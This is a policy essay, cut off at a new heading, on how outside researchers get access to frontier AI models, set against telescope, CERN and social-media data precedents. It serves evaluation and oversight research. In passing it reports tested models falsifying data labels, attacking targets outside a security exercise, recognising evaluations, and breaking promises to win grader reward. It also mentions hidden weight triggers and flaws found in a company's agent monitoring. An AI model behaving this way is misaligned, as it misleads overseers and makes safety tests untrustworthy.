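# Designing outside researchers' access to frontier AI models: lessons from telescopes, particle physics and social media data

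## What is being shared and who controls it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and the company that builds one usually keeps it on computers it controls. Outside researchers, who do not work for the company, need its cooperation and written terms of access to test the model for dangerous abilities, work out how it reaches its answers or check the company's statements about it. Astronomers, particle physicists and social media researchers have faced the same difficulty. In every case there is a host, which owns or runs the telescope, detector, data or model, and a gatekeeper, which can accept or refuse applications, and an AI company is normally both.

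In AI this dependence is recent. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and counted as large those in the top quarter by computing power used, relative to models of the same period. Academic labs built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. By 2024 industry was producing nearly 90% of notable models, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. The same paper cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run models) at a time.

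Many academics have turned to models that companies give away. Google released the language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Access affects what researchers study, which is one reason the terms of access matter even to people who never apply.

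### What a company holds

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run, alter and copy the model. The company also saves copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A researcher with a series of checkpoints can find out when an ability or an unwanted behavior first appeared.

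As a model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model arrives at its output, need to see these, but ordinary customers do not. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving several testing organisations direct access to this reasoning, because it can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Some testers also received versions of the model without its safety mitigations, so that they could measure what it can do without those mitigations.

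Companies say little about their training data. OpenAI's documentation for its o3 and o4-mini models lists the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers as sources. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* judged that this left unclear exactly how OpenAI acquired the data.

Records of use, the logs of what people ask and what the model replies, are even harder for outsiders to replace. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending about 8.4 million messages. It also reports that the fifth of researchers in each field who use it most devote nearly 7% of their requests to tasks that would take four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for their colleagues. Nobody can check these findings about how science is changing without access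 to the logs.

The public sees only the interface, which is either a chat window or an API (application programming interface) that a customer's software uses to send text to the model and get text back.

### Lending a model without giving it away

Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that an AI model, like other software, is both a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on and a tool they can use. A developer can publish the file, or it can keep the file and let people use the model through an interface that controls what they can do with it. Shevlane calls the second option structured access.

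The arrangement needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can build them into the model or into the process for getting an account. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3. Approved users accessed it over the internet, and OpenAI could monitor what they did, change its rules and block anyone who broke them.

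In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane uses the chatbot DialoGPT to illustrate the problem with publishing only part of a model. Its makers at Microsoft worried about its offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get nothing out of it without that code, but they could find a substitute online and get full use of the model. No intermediate level of disclosure would have allowed the good uses while blocking the bad ones. A developer also cannot take back published information or stop recipients from passing it on, whereas one that has kept the model file can still withdraw access. Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible.

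A developer that controls access to its model can cut off critics as well as spammers. Shevlane considers the objection that structured access centralises power in AI companies, and his reply relies on institutions outside the technique. Governments could require companies to give researchers some minimum level of access, or an independent body could host many developers' models and decide who gets what access. His reply seems right, but the fairness of structured access would still depend on who runs it.

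Outsiders had three channels of access in late 2026. Research credits and seats let academics use publicly available models at the company's expense. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* sets the usual grant at $1,000 of API use, while OpenAI gives up to the same amount and plans free accounts for 100,000 researchers through 2027. For testing before release, companies give a few chosen organisations early checkpoints of a model that the public cannot yet use. Embedded evaluators, whom OpenAI calls embedded assessors, work within the company with some of the access its staff have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other organisations a month later.

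Embedding goes beyond what Shevlane considered, since it gives outsiders access to the company as well as the model. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for it on the grounds that many risks depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. A tester with only API access cannot see, for example, whether anyone at the company reads the alerts.

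### Three precedents

Researchers who fail to get access to the James Webb Space Telescope cannot build another, and the same is true of a frontier model. NASA and the European and Canadian space agencies paid for Webb with public money. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs its science operations, and panels of astronomers rank the proposals for observing time. STScI's *Researchers Submit Record Number of Ambitious Proposals for Webb's Fifth Year* lists 8,000 hours for the cycle beginning in July 2026. CASCA's *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals* (2026), a notice from Canada's astronomical society, lists up to 7,700 for the cycle after that. Astronomers responded to the Cycle 6 call with 3,639 proposals for 138,460 hours, according to a notice on STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity* page. The oversubscription, or time requested divided by time available, was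 therefore 18 to 1. Webb is an extreme case, since De Becker (2026), in *How to access astronomical observation facilities?*, gives figures of between about 1.5 and 5 for several large ground-based telescopes.

Access works differently at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states pay for the laboratory and its accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes beams of protons together inside several detectors. Collaborations of universities and institutes, the largest with thousands of scientists, built the detectors and run them, mostly with money from their own national funders. Each detector records collisions for its whole collaboration at once, so physicists don't book hours on it. The beams cross up to 40 million times a second, which is too often to record every collision, so electronics and software discard nearly all the data within moments.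 Recording capacity is therefore scarce, and so are people who know the detector well enough to run and calibrate it. Scientists gain access mainly by belonging to an institute that has joined a collaboration and does its share of that work.

A social media platform is a business that gets most of its money from advertisers and its posts from users, and the company runs the system that determines who sees what. Researchers want its data to study topics like the spread of false stories or the effect of recommendations on teenagers. The data are abundant and cost almost nothing to copy, but researchers lack permission to use them and the company staff time needed to extract and document them. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now gives vetted researchers a legal route to some non-public data. Platforms have also experimented voluntarily. Shevlane mentions a project in which Twitter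 and OpenMined, a community that builds privacy tools, set out to let external groups audit Twitter's models and datasets.

### How far the comparison holds

Rules for sharing something that runs out will not necessarily suit something that can be copied. When one team uses an hour on the Webb telescope, no other team can have that hour, but many teams can use the resulting data. De Becker explains that the team that requested an observation usually has exclusive access to its data for one year, after which anyone can get them from the archive. Recorded collisions, platform data and model weights can also be shared without being used up.

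Running the model uses computing power, but the limit is largely a budget. Anthropic receives thousands of applications for credits each month, and a thousand grants at the usual rate would come to $1 million of API use. The company could raise or lower that sum, whereas STScI has a fixed number of hours in the year to allocate. The closest equivalents to telescope time are probably staff attention and places for visiting researchers inside the company. The first embedded assessment, in March 2026, placed one METR staff member at Anthropic for three weeks, and Charnock and colleagues list the time such visits take from other work among the drawbacks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Time for testing before release is also limited, because unused weeks before a launch cannot be recovered. Astronomy's methods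 for rationing hours should work fairly well for these scarce places, but less well for credits, since a host could often offer more.

The cases differ more sharply in how much harm the shared material could do. Hardly anyone can do harm with a picture of a distant galaxy, and astronomers mainly guard unpublished results that a rival might get to first. Physicists at CERN are in much the same position. Social media data, however, contain private details about people who never agreed to take part in a study. In the 2010s an academic's personality-quiz app gathered data on tens of millions of Facebook users, which reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

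A version of a frontier model that answers any request will also answer dangerous ones, and a thief who copied the weights would have the model permanently. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers of the public report cannot judge whether every redaction served that aim, a problem that a telescope archive does not present.

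The comparison is weakest where the host is itself under study. An observatory has no stake in what a star is made of. De Becker remarks that observatories "love high oversubscription" because they can show it to funders as evidence of their importance, but that benefit doesn't depend on what the applicants find. The scientists who run a detector at CERN judge data from an instrument they built, and they would like it to discover something, but they are still studying nature. A social media platform has more at stake, because a study of what its recommendations do to people is a study of its product, and the result may bring bad press or a lawsuit.

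For AI, the answer depends on what the researcher is doing. A biologist who analyses genomes with a model through a free account is using it as astronomers use a telescope, and the company has good reason to welcome the results. An evaluator who tests whether the same model deceives its users is studying the company's own work. The METR researcher at Anthropic found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents, and Charnock and colleagues expect developers to worry that assessments will uncover improprieties with reputational or legal consequences.

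The same company decides how much the evaluator sees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Both points may be fair, but in astronomy the object under study does not control what researchers can observe.

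| Case | Does use consume it? | Can access cause harm or leak secrets? | Is the host the thing studied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space telescope | Observing hours, yes; archived data, no | Hardly; a rival may publish first | No |
| Detector at CERN | Running time and expert labour, yes; recorded data, no | Hardly; a rival may publish first | No, though the analysts built the instrument |
| Social media platform | Staff time, yes; data, no | Yes: users' privacy and trade secrets | Often |
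| Frontier AI model | Computing power and staff time, yes; weights, no | Yes: misuse, theft of the weights and trade secrets | Yes when researchers evaluate the model or the company; no when they use the model as a tool |

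## Matching the level of access to the research question

Every form of access to a frontier model places some burden on the host, so applicants need to show which forms their study requires. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, call this minimum "minimal sufficient access". Researchers can work it out by starting from the claim they hope to publish. They ask what else could explain the same observations, and what they would have to see or change to rule that explanation out. The answer usually determines what kind of access they need. It also shows which versions of the model they need, what the host must disclose and roughly how long the work will take.

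Researchers can do some studies without any company's cooperation by using a model with public weights, provided it shows the behavior they want to study. There is little point in searching a model for the mechanism behind an ability it lacks. A researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed gave the example of variable binding, in which a user tells the model that x and y stand for certain words and then uses the letters in their place. GPT-4 managed this easily, while the large open models of the time struggled.

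### What researchers needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager analysed 66 AI safety papers, interviewed 12 researchers and sorted access into five categories. Sampling means sending prompts automatically and collecting the outputs. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new material. Inspecting means examining the model's internals, such as its weights and activations, and modifying means changing them. "Meta" access covers training data, checkpoints, documentation, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

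The access researchers needed varied widely by field. Those working on evaluation, which means measuring what models can do and how safely they behave, mostly needed sampling, though in large volumes. Almost three quarters of the papers on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, used fine-tuning. Robustness researchers, who study how models hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, needed both fine-tuning and gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to better meet an objective. Interpretability research required the most access, since many of its methods involve reading and altering both weights and activations. None of the alignment or interpretability papers relied on an API alone.

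These counts show how people used the access they had, which may not be the access they needed. Almost half of the papers studied a model that the researchers or their organisation had built, but only one of the 18 academic papers did. The interviews give some evidence of need. Seven researchers, all mainly academics, said that access could decide whether they pursued a project at all, and eight complained of missing information. One author tried to explain a model's odd behavior by assuming, wrongly, that its developer had trained it with human feedback. A line of documentation would have prevented the mistake, but the author learned only after publication that the explanation didn't apply.

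Bucknall and Trager recommended an API for researchers, with fine-tuning, more detailed outputs, model families, better documentation and stable versions. They left out access to model internals, which was sensitive and supported research methods that were still immature. Sampling was enough for many evaluations in 2023, but some interviewees expected to need more access as models became more capable.

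### The 2026 taxonomy

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what a host can give outsiders who test models for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. It distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time.

At the lowest level of access, outsiders get nothing before release and can test only the commercial product, whose safeguards may hide what the model can do. Black-box access lets them query the model before release and read its outputs, but not its internals. More extensive black-box access may also include checkpoints, the model's raw reasoning, a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn input and output filters on or off. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the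 model selects its words, and a limited view of its internals. With white-box access, evaluators can read and change activations, work with gradients, and fine-tune the model toward an objective they define.

Log-probabilities, a form of grey-box access, show how deeper access can save work. They give the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 1% of the time. An evaluator who estimates a rate *p* from *n* sampled answers has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), so estimating this rate to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 9,500 answers. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can get the rate from a single query, provided that the answer is one token long and the model doesn't write out its reasoning first.

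A company can disclose four types of information to outside researchers: training data, deployment settings, its own evaluations and its safety measures. For each type, disclosure can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no answer on whether the company's results contradict the outsiders' findings. Substantial disclosure adds methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts. For training data, disclosure ranges from a list of excluded topics to a detailed breakdown and permission to query the datasets.

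Time frames range from no access before release to more than 20 business days, though in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had allowed more than 20. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

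Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, which they match to three standards in the EU code.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on own data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Reading and changing activations; gradients; fine-tuning toward own objective; direct access to filters |
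| Training data | Excluded sources, hazardous topics included, areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents, selection methods, safety precautions |
| Deployment | Standing instructions to the model, its tools and permissions | Non-public tool and data connections, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Assertions about results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts, analysis of safeguards |
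| Safety measures | List of measures, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety datasets, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

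Deeper access creates more risk and more work for the company. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a record of how evaluators got past the filters would help an attacker who stole it. A malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version. Even honest evaluators may carry know-how from one company to another if they work for several. Staff have to set up safeguards and supervise the evaluators, perhaps with a dedicated liaison. A long evaluation can also delay a release.

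Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and interfaces that keep the weights on the host's servers. They describe Level 2 as "clearly within reach", which seems plausible because companies had already offered most of its components at some point. The case for Level 3 is less tested, since Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

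The levels are also somewhat inconsistent. Charnock and colleagues describe Level 1 as leaving too little time to design or rerun tests, yet they assign it at least 20 business days, which they elsewhere say is enough for both. Applicants will probably do better to request individual items than a level. The value of one item can also depend on another. A host that can spare only a few days might offer log-probabilities so that evaluators need fewer samples, but extensive documentation would be of little use because they would have no time to read it. Some kinds of access have no substitute. For example, a hidden trigger in the weights may be very hard to find through prompts alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

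### What it takes to use access

A study needs more than permission. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making part of an AI system available and making it accessible, and groups the practical conditions for access under three headings. Resourcing covers hardware, storage and the cost of running or adapting the model. Technical usability includes interfaces, the ability to fine-tune, licences, restrictions by age or country, and the skill the work requires. Utility depends on factors such as the languages the model handles well, the length of text it accepts and the quality of its documentation.

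Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. Running it at full precision with its longest inputs took 12 high-end GPUs at about $25,000 each, roughly three times as many as a typical academic could use. For such a researcher, an API to a closed model might be more accessible than the weights of an open one. A request for access should therefore include a budget and the names of people who can do the work.

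### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, describes a much shorter test than the EU code envisages. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had access to a near-final version for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. Apollo tested the model in six simulated environments, including a research task about the welfare of AI models, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

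Seventeen cases in 10,000 imply an underlying rate of roughly 0.10% to 0.27% in that environment, far below Sol's, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Three days of fast access is enough to measure even a rare behavior if the test is ready beforehand.

A short testing period can also show that a model sometimes behaves in a particular way. UK AISI, which also had limited testing time, gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

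Apollo could not establish how Astra behaves when it does not suspect a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.5, was 27.7% at high effort. A model that recognises tests may behave well only in tests, and another 10,000 runs of the same test would not remove that doubt. Apollo also had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it could not check whether Sol recognised the tests less often. The fall from 36% to 0.17% might therefore reflect better conduct or better recognition of tests.

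Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* concludes that the low rates are not substantial evidence either way about the alignment of OpenAI's Astra. More time might have helped Apollo build environments that Astra was less likely to recognize as tests, or investigate how recognizing them affected its behavior. In October, Apollo found less misbehavior in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon than in its predecessors, but a rise in such remarks again reduced Apollo's confidence. The interviewees who expected in 2023 that access to prompts and outputs would become insufficient seem to have been right.

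### Keeping the same version

OpenAI calls the version that Apollo tested representative of the released model, but readers can't verify this. Longer testing can make the problem worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. A host could reduce this problem by letting evaluators start on an early checkpoint and rerun their main tests on the last one.

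If a model changes after release, a researcher who repeats a study and gets a different result cannot tell whether the original finding was wrong or the change in the model explains the difference. If the company has retired the model, nobody can repeat the study. Saved transcripts let others check the analysis, as archived telescope data do, but they don't let researchers ask the model new questions. Solaiman and colleagues note that models behind an API can change without notice, while a researcher who runs a local copy keeps the same version. Changes between versions can also affect a company's own comparisons. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

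Fixing the weights is not enough to make research reproducible either, because a deployed system may have many filters around the model, which can change rapidly (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024). *External researcher access to closed foundation models* found that most developers said too little about versions and filters for others to reproduce research, although Google already offered fixed versions of its Gemini models and published the dates when it would discontinue them.

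An access agreement should therefore name the model version, the filters, the standing instructions and the sampling settings. It should also state how long the host will keep that combination available. This period should extend past publication, because other researchers can't start replicating a result until they have read it.

### Three studies, from question to access

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model judges job applications differently when only the applicant's name changes. Chance is the main alternative explanation for any difference, so the study needs many answers to matched prompts from one fixed version of the model. If the model recommends about half of all applicants, the researcher needs around 4,350 answers for each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of three percentage points. That is too many to collect by typing into a chat window,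 but an ordinary API account is enough. At $3 per million input tokens, the early 2025 price that Solaiman and colleagues list for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8,700 applications of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $26, plus a little for one-word answers.

The host must also disclose any hidden instructions and filters. Harrington and Vermeulen mention that the image generators DALL-E and Gemini once added text to users' prompts to make the people pictured more diverse. Anyone who studied bias without knowing this would have attributed the effect of the added text to the model. The filters should stay on if the study concerns what the public receives, but the host has to switch them off if it concerns the underlying model. The researcher doesn't need pre-release access, fine-tuning or activations, and needs information about the training data only if the study also tries to explain where a bias came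 from.

A study of activations could address a question that Apollo's test left open, which is whether a model internally represents that it is being evaluated even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. The researcher would run the model on tests and on ordinary tasks, record activations at several points inside it, and train a probe (a simple classifier) to tell the two apart from those activations. The probe might only detect differences in wording, so it must also work on new kinds of test. If it does, the information is present inside the model. To find out whether the model acts on that information, the researcher must alter the activations and see whether behavior changes.

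The two claims require different minimum levels of access, because reading activations is grey-box access and altering them is white-box. Neither necessarily requires a copy of the weights. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the exact activations it learns from. The host could run the researcher's code on its own machines and return only the probe's accuracy. Withholding the activations helps protect the weights, since someone with comprehensive access to activations can work out an approximation of the weights. The researcher would still need to know something about the model's layout, and one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that any such arrangement would reveal much of it. The study needs one fixed version of the model and probably more than 20 business days of access, but no training data or checkpoints.

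The third question is whether training rewarded a bad behavior. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers want. Researchers cannot tell from behavior alone which aim it learned, because both lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

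Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of each of several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. At an earlier checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. Late in training, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

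Højmark and colleagues have some evidence from a set of coding tests that the later checkpoint was not simply more easily swayed by documents. When the documents set other parties, such as users and developers, against each other and left the grader out, the effect changed comparatively little during training.

This study needs at least two checkpoints from the same run and permission to fine-tune them, which corresponds to Level 2. It does not need activations or the training data. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would be easier, but the model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. Visible reasoning is useful but not decisive, because OpenAI reports that by the end of such training, models' reasoning about tests and grading could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to say whether a model thought it was in training. Researchers could run part of the study on gpt-oss-120b,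 a model with public weights.

These results show that the tendency grew during training, but they don't quite show that training rewarded it. An outsider would need the dishonest and honest attempts, along with their scores, to establish that the grader scored the dishonest ones higher. The taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues has no entry for either attempts or scores.

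## Choosing who decides on applications

In AI, someone at the company whose model is under study normally decides whether to grant a researcher access. Telescope owners have left the choice of projects to a separate operator, Facebook once let academics choose, and the EU has given some decisions about platform data to regulators. These decision-makers differ in who can overrule them, whether they give reasons and whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

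### The company's own staff

Company staff decide who receives research credits from OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. OpenAI reviews applications every three months. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must work at an academic institution, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, in a country where OpenAI offers its API. Reviewers check that the applicant and institution are genuine and that the proposal fits the programme's "objectives and research priorities". The credits last a year, and researchers who change university cannot take them along.

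OpenAI lists broad priorities, including fairness, misuse, robustness, effects on society and interpretability, although interpretability research usually needs more than the API access the credits buy. OpenAI emails applicants after the review but does not promise an explanation. It mentions appeals only for researchers who have received a warning or lost access to their accounts.

Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and funds only the safety and alignment topics it considers high priority. It reserves the right to reject applications "for any reason" and does not explain its decisions. It doesn't notify unsuccessful applicants, but they can apply again later. Anthropic's *AI for Science Program Rules*, which govern a similar scheme for scientists, give the company "sole discretion" and bind applicants to its decisions.

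There is a practical excuse for this, since explaining thousands of refusals of such small grants would take a lot of staff time. A rejected researcher can also buy the same access. Who decides matters much more for access that is not on sale, such as to a model before its release or a version without safeguards.

Applicants have fewer formal routes to that kind of access. Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for a "very limited number" of testing partnerships outside the credit programme. Its enforcement team also treats programme members like any other customers, which is a problem for researchers who deliberately provoke a model into breaking its rules. Their chance of an exemption depends partly on their contacts, because those already working closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek one for them. Anthropic refers other researchers who work on getting past its safeguards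 to a scheme that pays for reports of such weaknesses.

OpenAI has at least once invited open applications for access to unreleased models. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) offered safety researchers access to models including o3-mini. The company could read the researchers' prompts and the models' replies to enforce the terms, and could stop their access.

Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers in 2024 and concluded that control over selection lets companies favour research that suits their priorities or threatens them less commercially. They also doubted that the selection processes had enough resources or transparency to earn trust. Outsiders cannot easily test whether companies favour convenient research, because when a company gives no reasons for rejecting a proposal, nobody else can tell whether the proposal was weak or unwelcome.

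### A separate operator or an academic body

NASA owns the Webb telescope but does not choose what it observes. It pays a consortium of universities to run the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), whose director decides on proposals with advice from the panels that rank them. The director can also award up to a tenth of the observing time outside the annual competition, and in 2024 the institute set aside about 500 hours of that time to look for atmospheres on rocky planets around other stars. Applicants have usually received comments from the panels, and those who disagree with a rejection can revise their proposal and resubmit it the next year.

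STScI has another advantage as a gatekeeper because it also schedules the telescope, so it can provide the time it awards. An academic intermediary may have to rely on the host for access. Social Science One, founded in 2018, let academics select projects that would use Facebook data, but Facebook still had to supply the data and did so late. Such an intermediary can promise applicants reasons for its decisions and even an appeal, but a successful appeal helps an applicant little if the host does not provide access.

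### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators require large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to their data. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that helps enforce the act. The coordinator in the country where a company has its EU base decides on requests for the company's non-public data. For many large American companies, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

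Researchers apply for non-public data under Article 40(4). They must belong to a research organisation. Harrington and Vermeulen explain that this means a university, institute or similar body that mainly does research, either without profit or with a recognised public-interest mission. The two worried that this requirement might exclude people at organisations that also campaign. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that does research and campaigns, has since obtained vetted access.

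The coordinator checks each application against a list of conditions:

- The researchers are independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work.
- They can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal information.
- The project needs the data it requests, and the request is proportionate.
- The project will help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge what the company does about them.
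- The researchers commit to publishing the results free of charge.

Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists systemic risks including the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's wellbeing. Any project that meets the conditions should get access, so the coordinator does not rank the applications. This would not be possible at a telescope with limited hours.

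Researchers may also apply through the coordinator in their own country, which sends an initial assessment to the coordinator in the company's country for a decision. If the latter approves the application, the applicants become vetted researchers for that project only, and it sends the company a request that specifies the data and a deadline.

The company then has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that providing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

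Much of this could not start working until the Commission settled the details in a delegated act, a supplementary regulation. The Commission adopted the act in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October that year. It created a single online portal for applications, gave coordinators 80 working days to decide on them, and required companies to publish an overview of the data they hold. Coordinators must tell rejected applicants why they failed, and those applicants can in principle go to a national court. A company that still objects after the coordinator's ruling can ask for mediation.

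Eighty working days is 16 weeks. If the company then objects and each side uses its full 15 days, nearly five months will pass before the company has to start preparing the data.

Even a successful applicant may have to argue with the company about which data it must provide. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the act nor the delegated act defines "data". Platforms tend to take the word to mean anonymised, aggregated figures in datasets they have already defined. A researcher may want something different, such as individual posts in context or evidence of how a recommendation system changed during an election.

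| Gatekeeper | Who selects | Who can overrule | Reasons for refusal | Appeal against refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff (OpenAI and Anthropic credits) | Employees | Nobody outside the company | OpenAI promises an email but no explanation; Anthropic sends nothing | None offered; researchers can reapply |
| Separate operator (STScI) | The director, on the advice of astronomers | The director can depart from the panels' ranking | Usually comments from the panel | In practice, a new proposal the next year |
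| Academic intermediary (Social Science One) | Academics | In effect the company, if it does not deliver | For the intermediary to decide | For the intermediary to decide |
| Regulator (Article 40(4)) | National coordinator | Courts; the company can request changes on two grounds | Yes | National courts |

### X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission's best-known enforcement cases on research access concern public data, which Article 40(12) covers. Researchers at nonprofits who have no university post can also use this provision, and they apply to the platform without needing a coordinator's approval. The platform's staff screen the applications, and a regulator steps in only if the screening is done badly.

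The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, in its first decision that a platform had broken the act. Pingen reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's terms prohibited researchers from collecting public information themselves, for example by scraping (using software to copy web pages automatically). X's formal application procedure created further obstacles. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and its paid "blue checkmarks", so it doesn't show how large a fine for obstructing researchers alone would be.

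X had 90 working days to propose remedies. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to screen applications faster, provide the data free of charge and stop using its terms to ban eligible researchers from scraping. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, judged the plan insufficient, mainly because the proposed audit was weak. The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 16 July 2026, after clarifying several points X had to consider. X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an outside audit. The deadline for fixing the problem will therefore fall more than three years after the case opened.

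The other cases are at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced that both companies appeared to be denying researchers adequate access to public data. A preliminary finding lets a company respond before the Commission decides. The Commission has since accepted binding commitments from Meta, on 30 November 2026, but *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes only how users can report posts and challenge moderation decisions. The dispute over researchers' access appears to be unresolved.

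The Commission can press companies hard, with fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, but researchers have less control over when it does so. Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a large platform directly for breaking the act. Amazon and Zalando both lost court challenges to their designations and have appealed.

### When the law reaches an AI service

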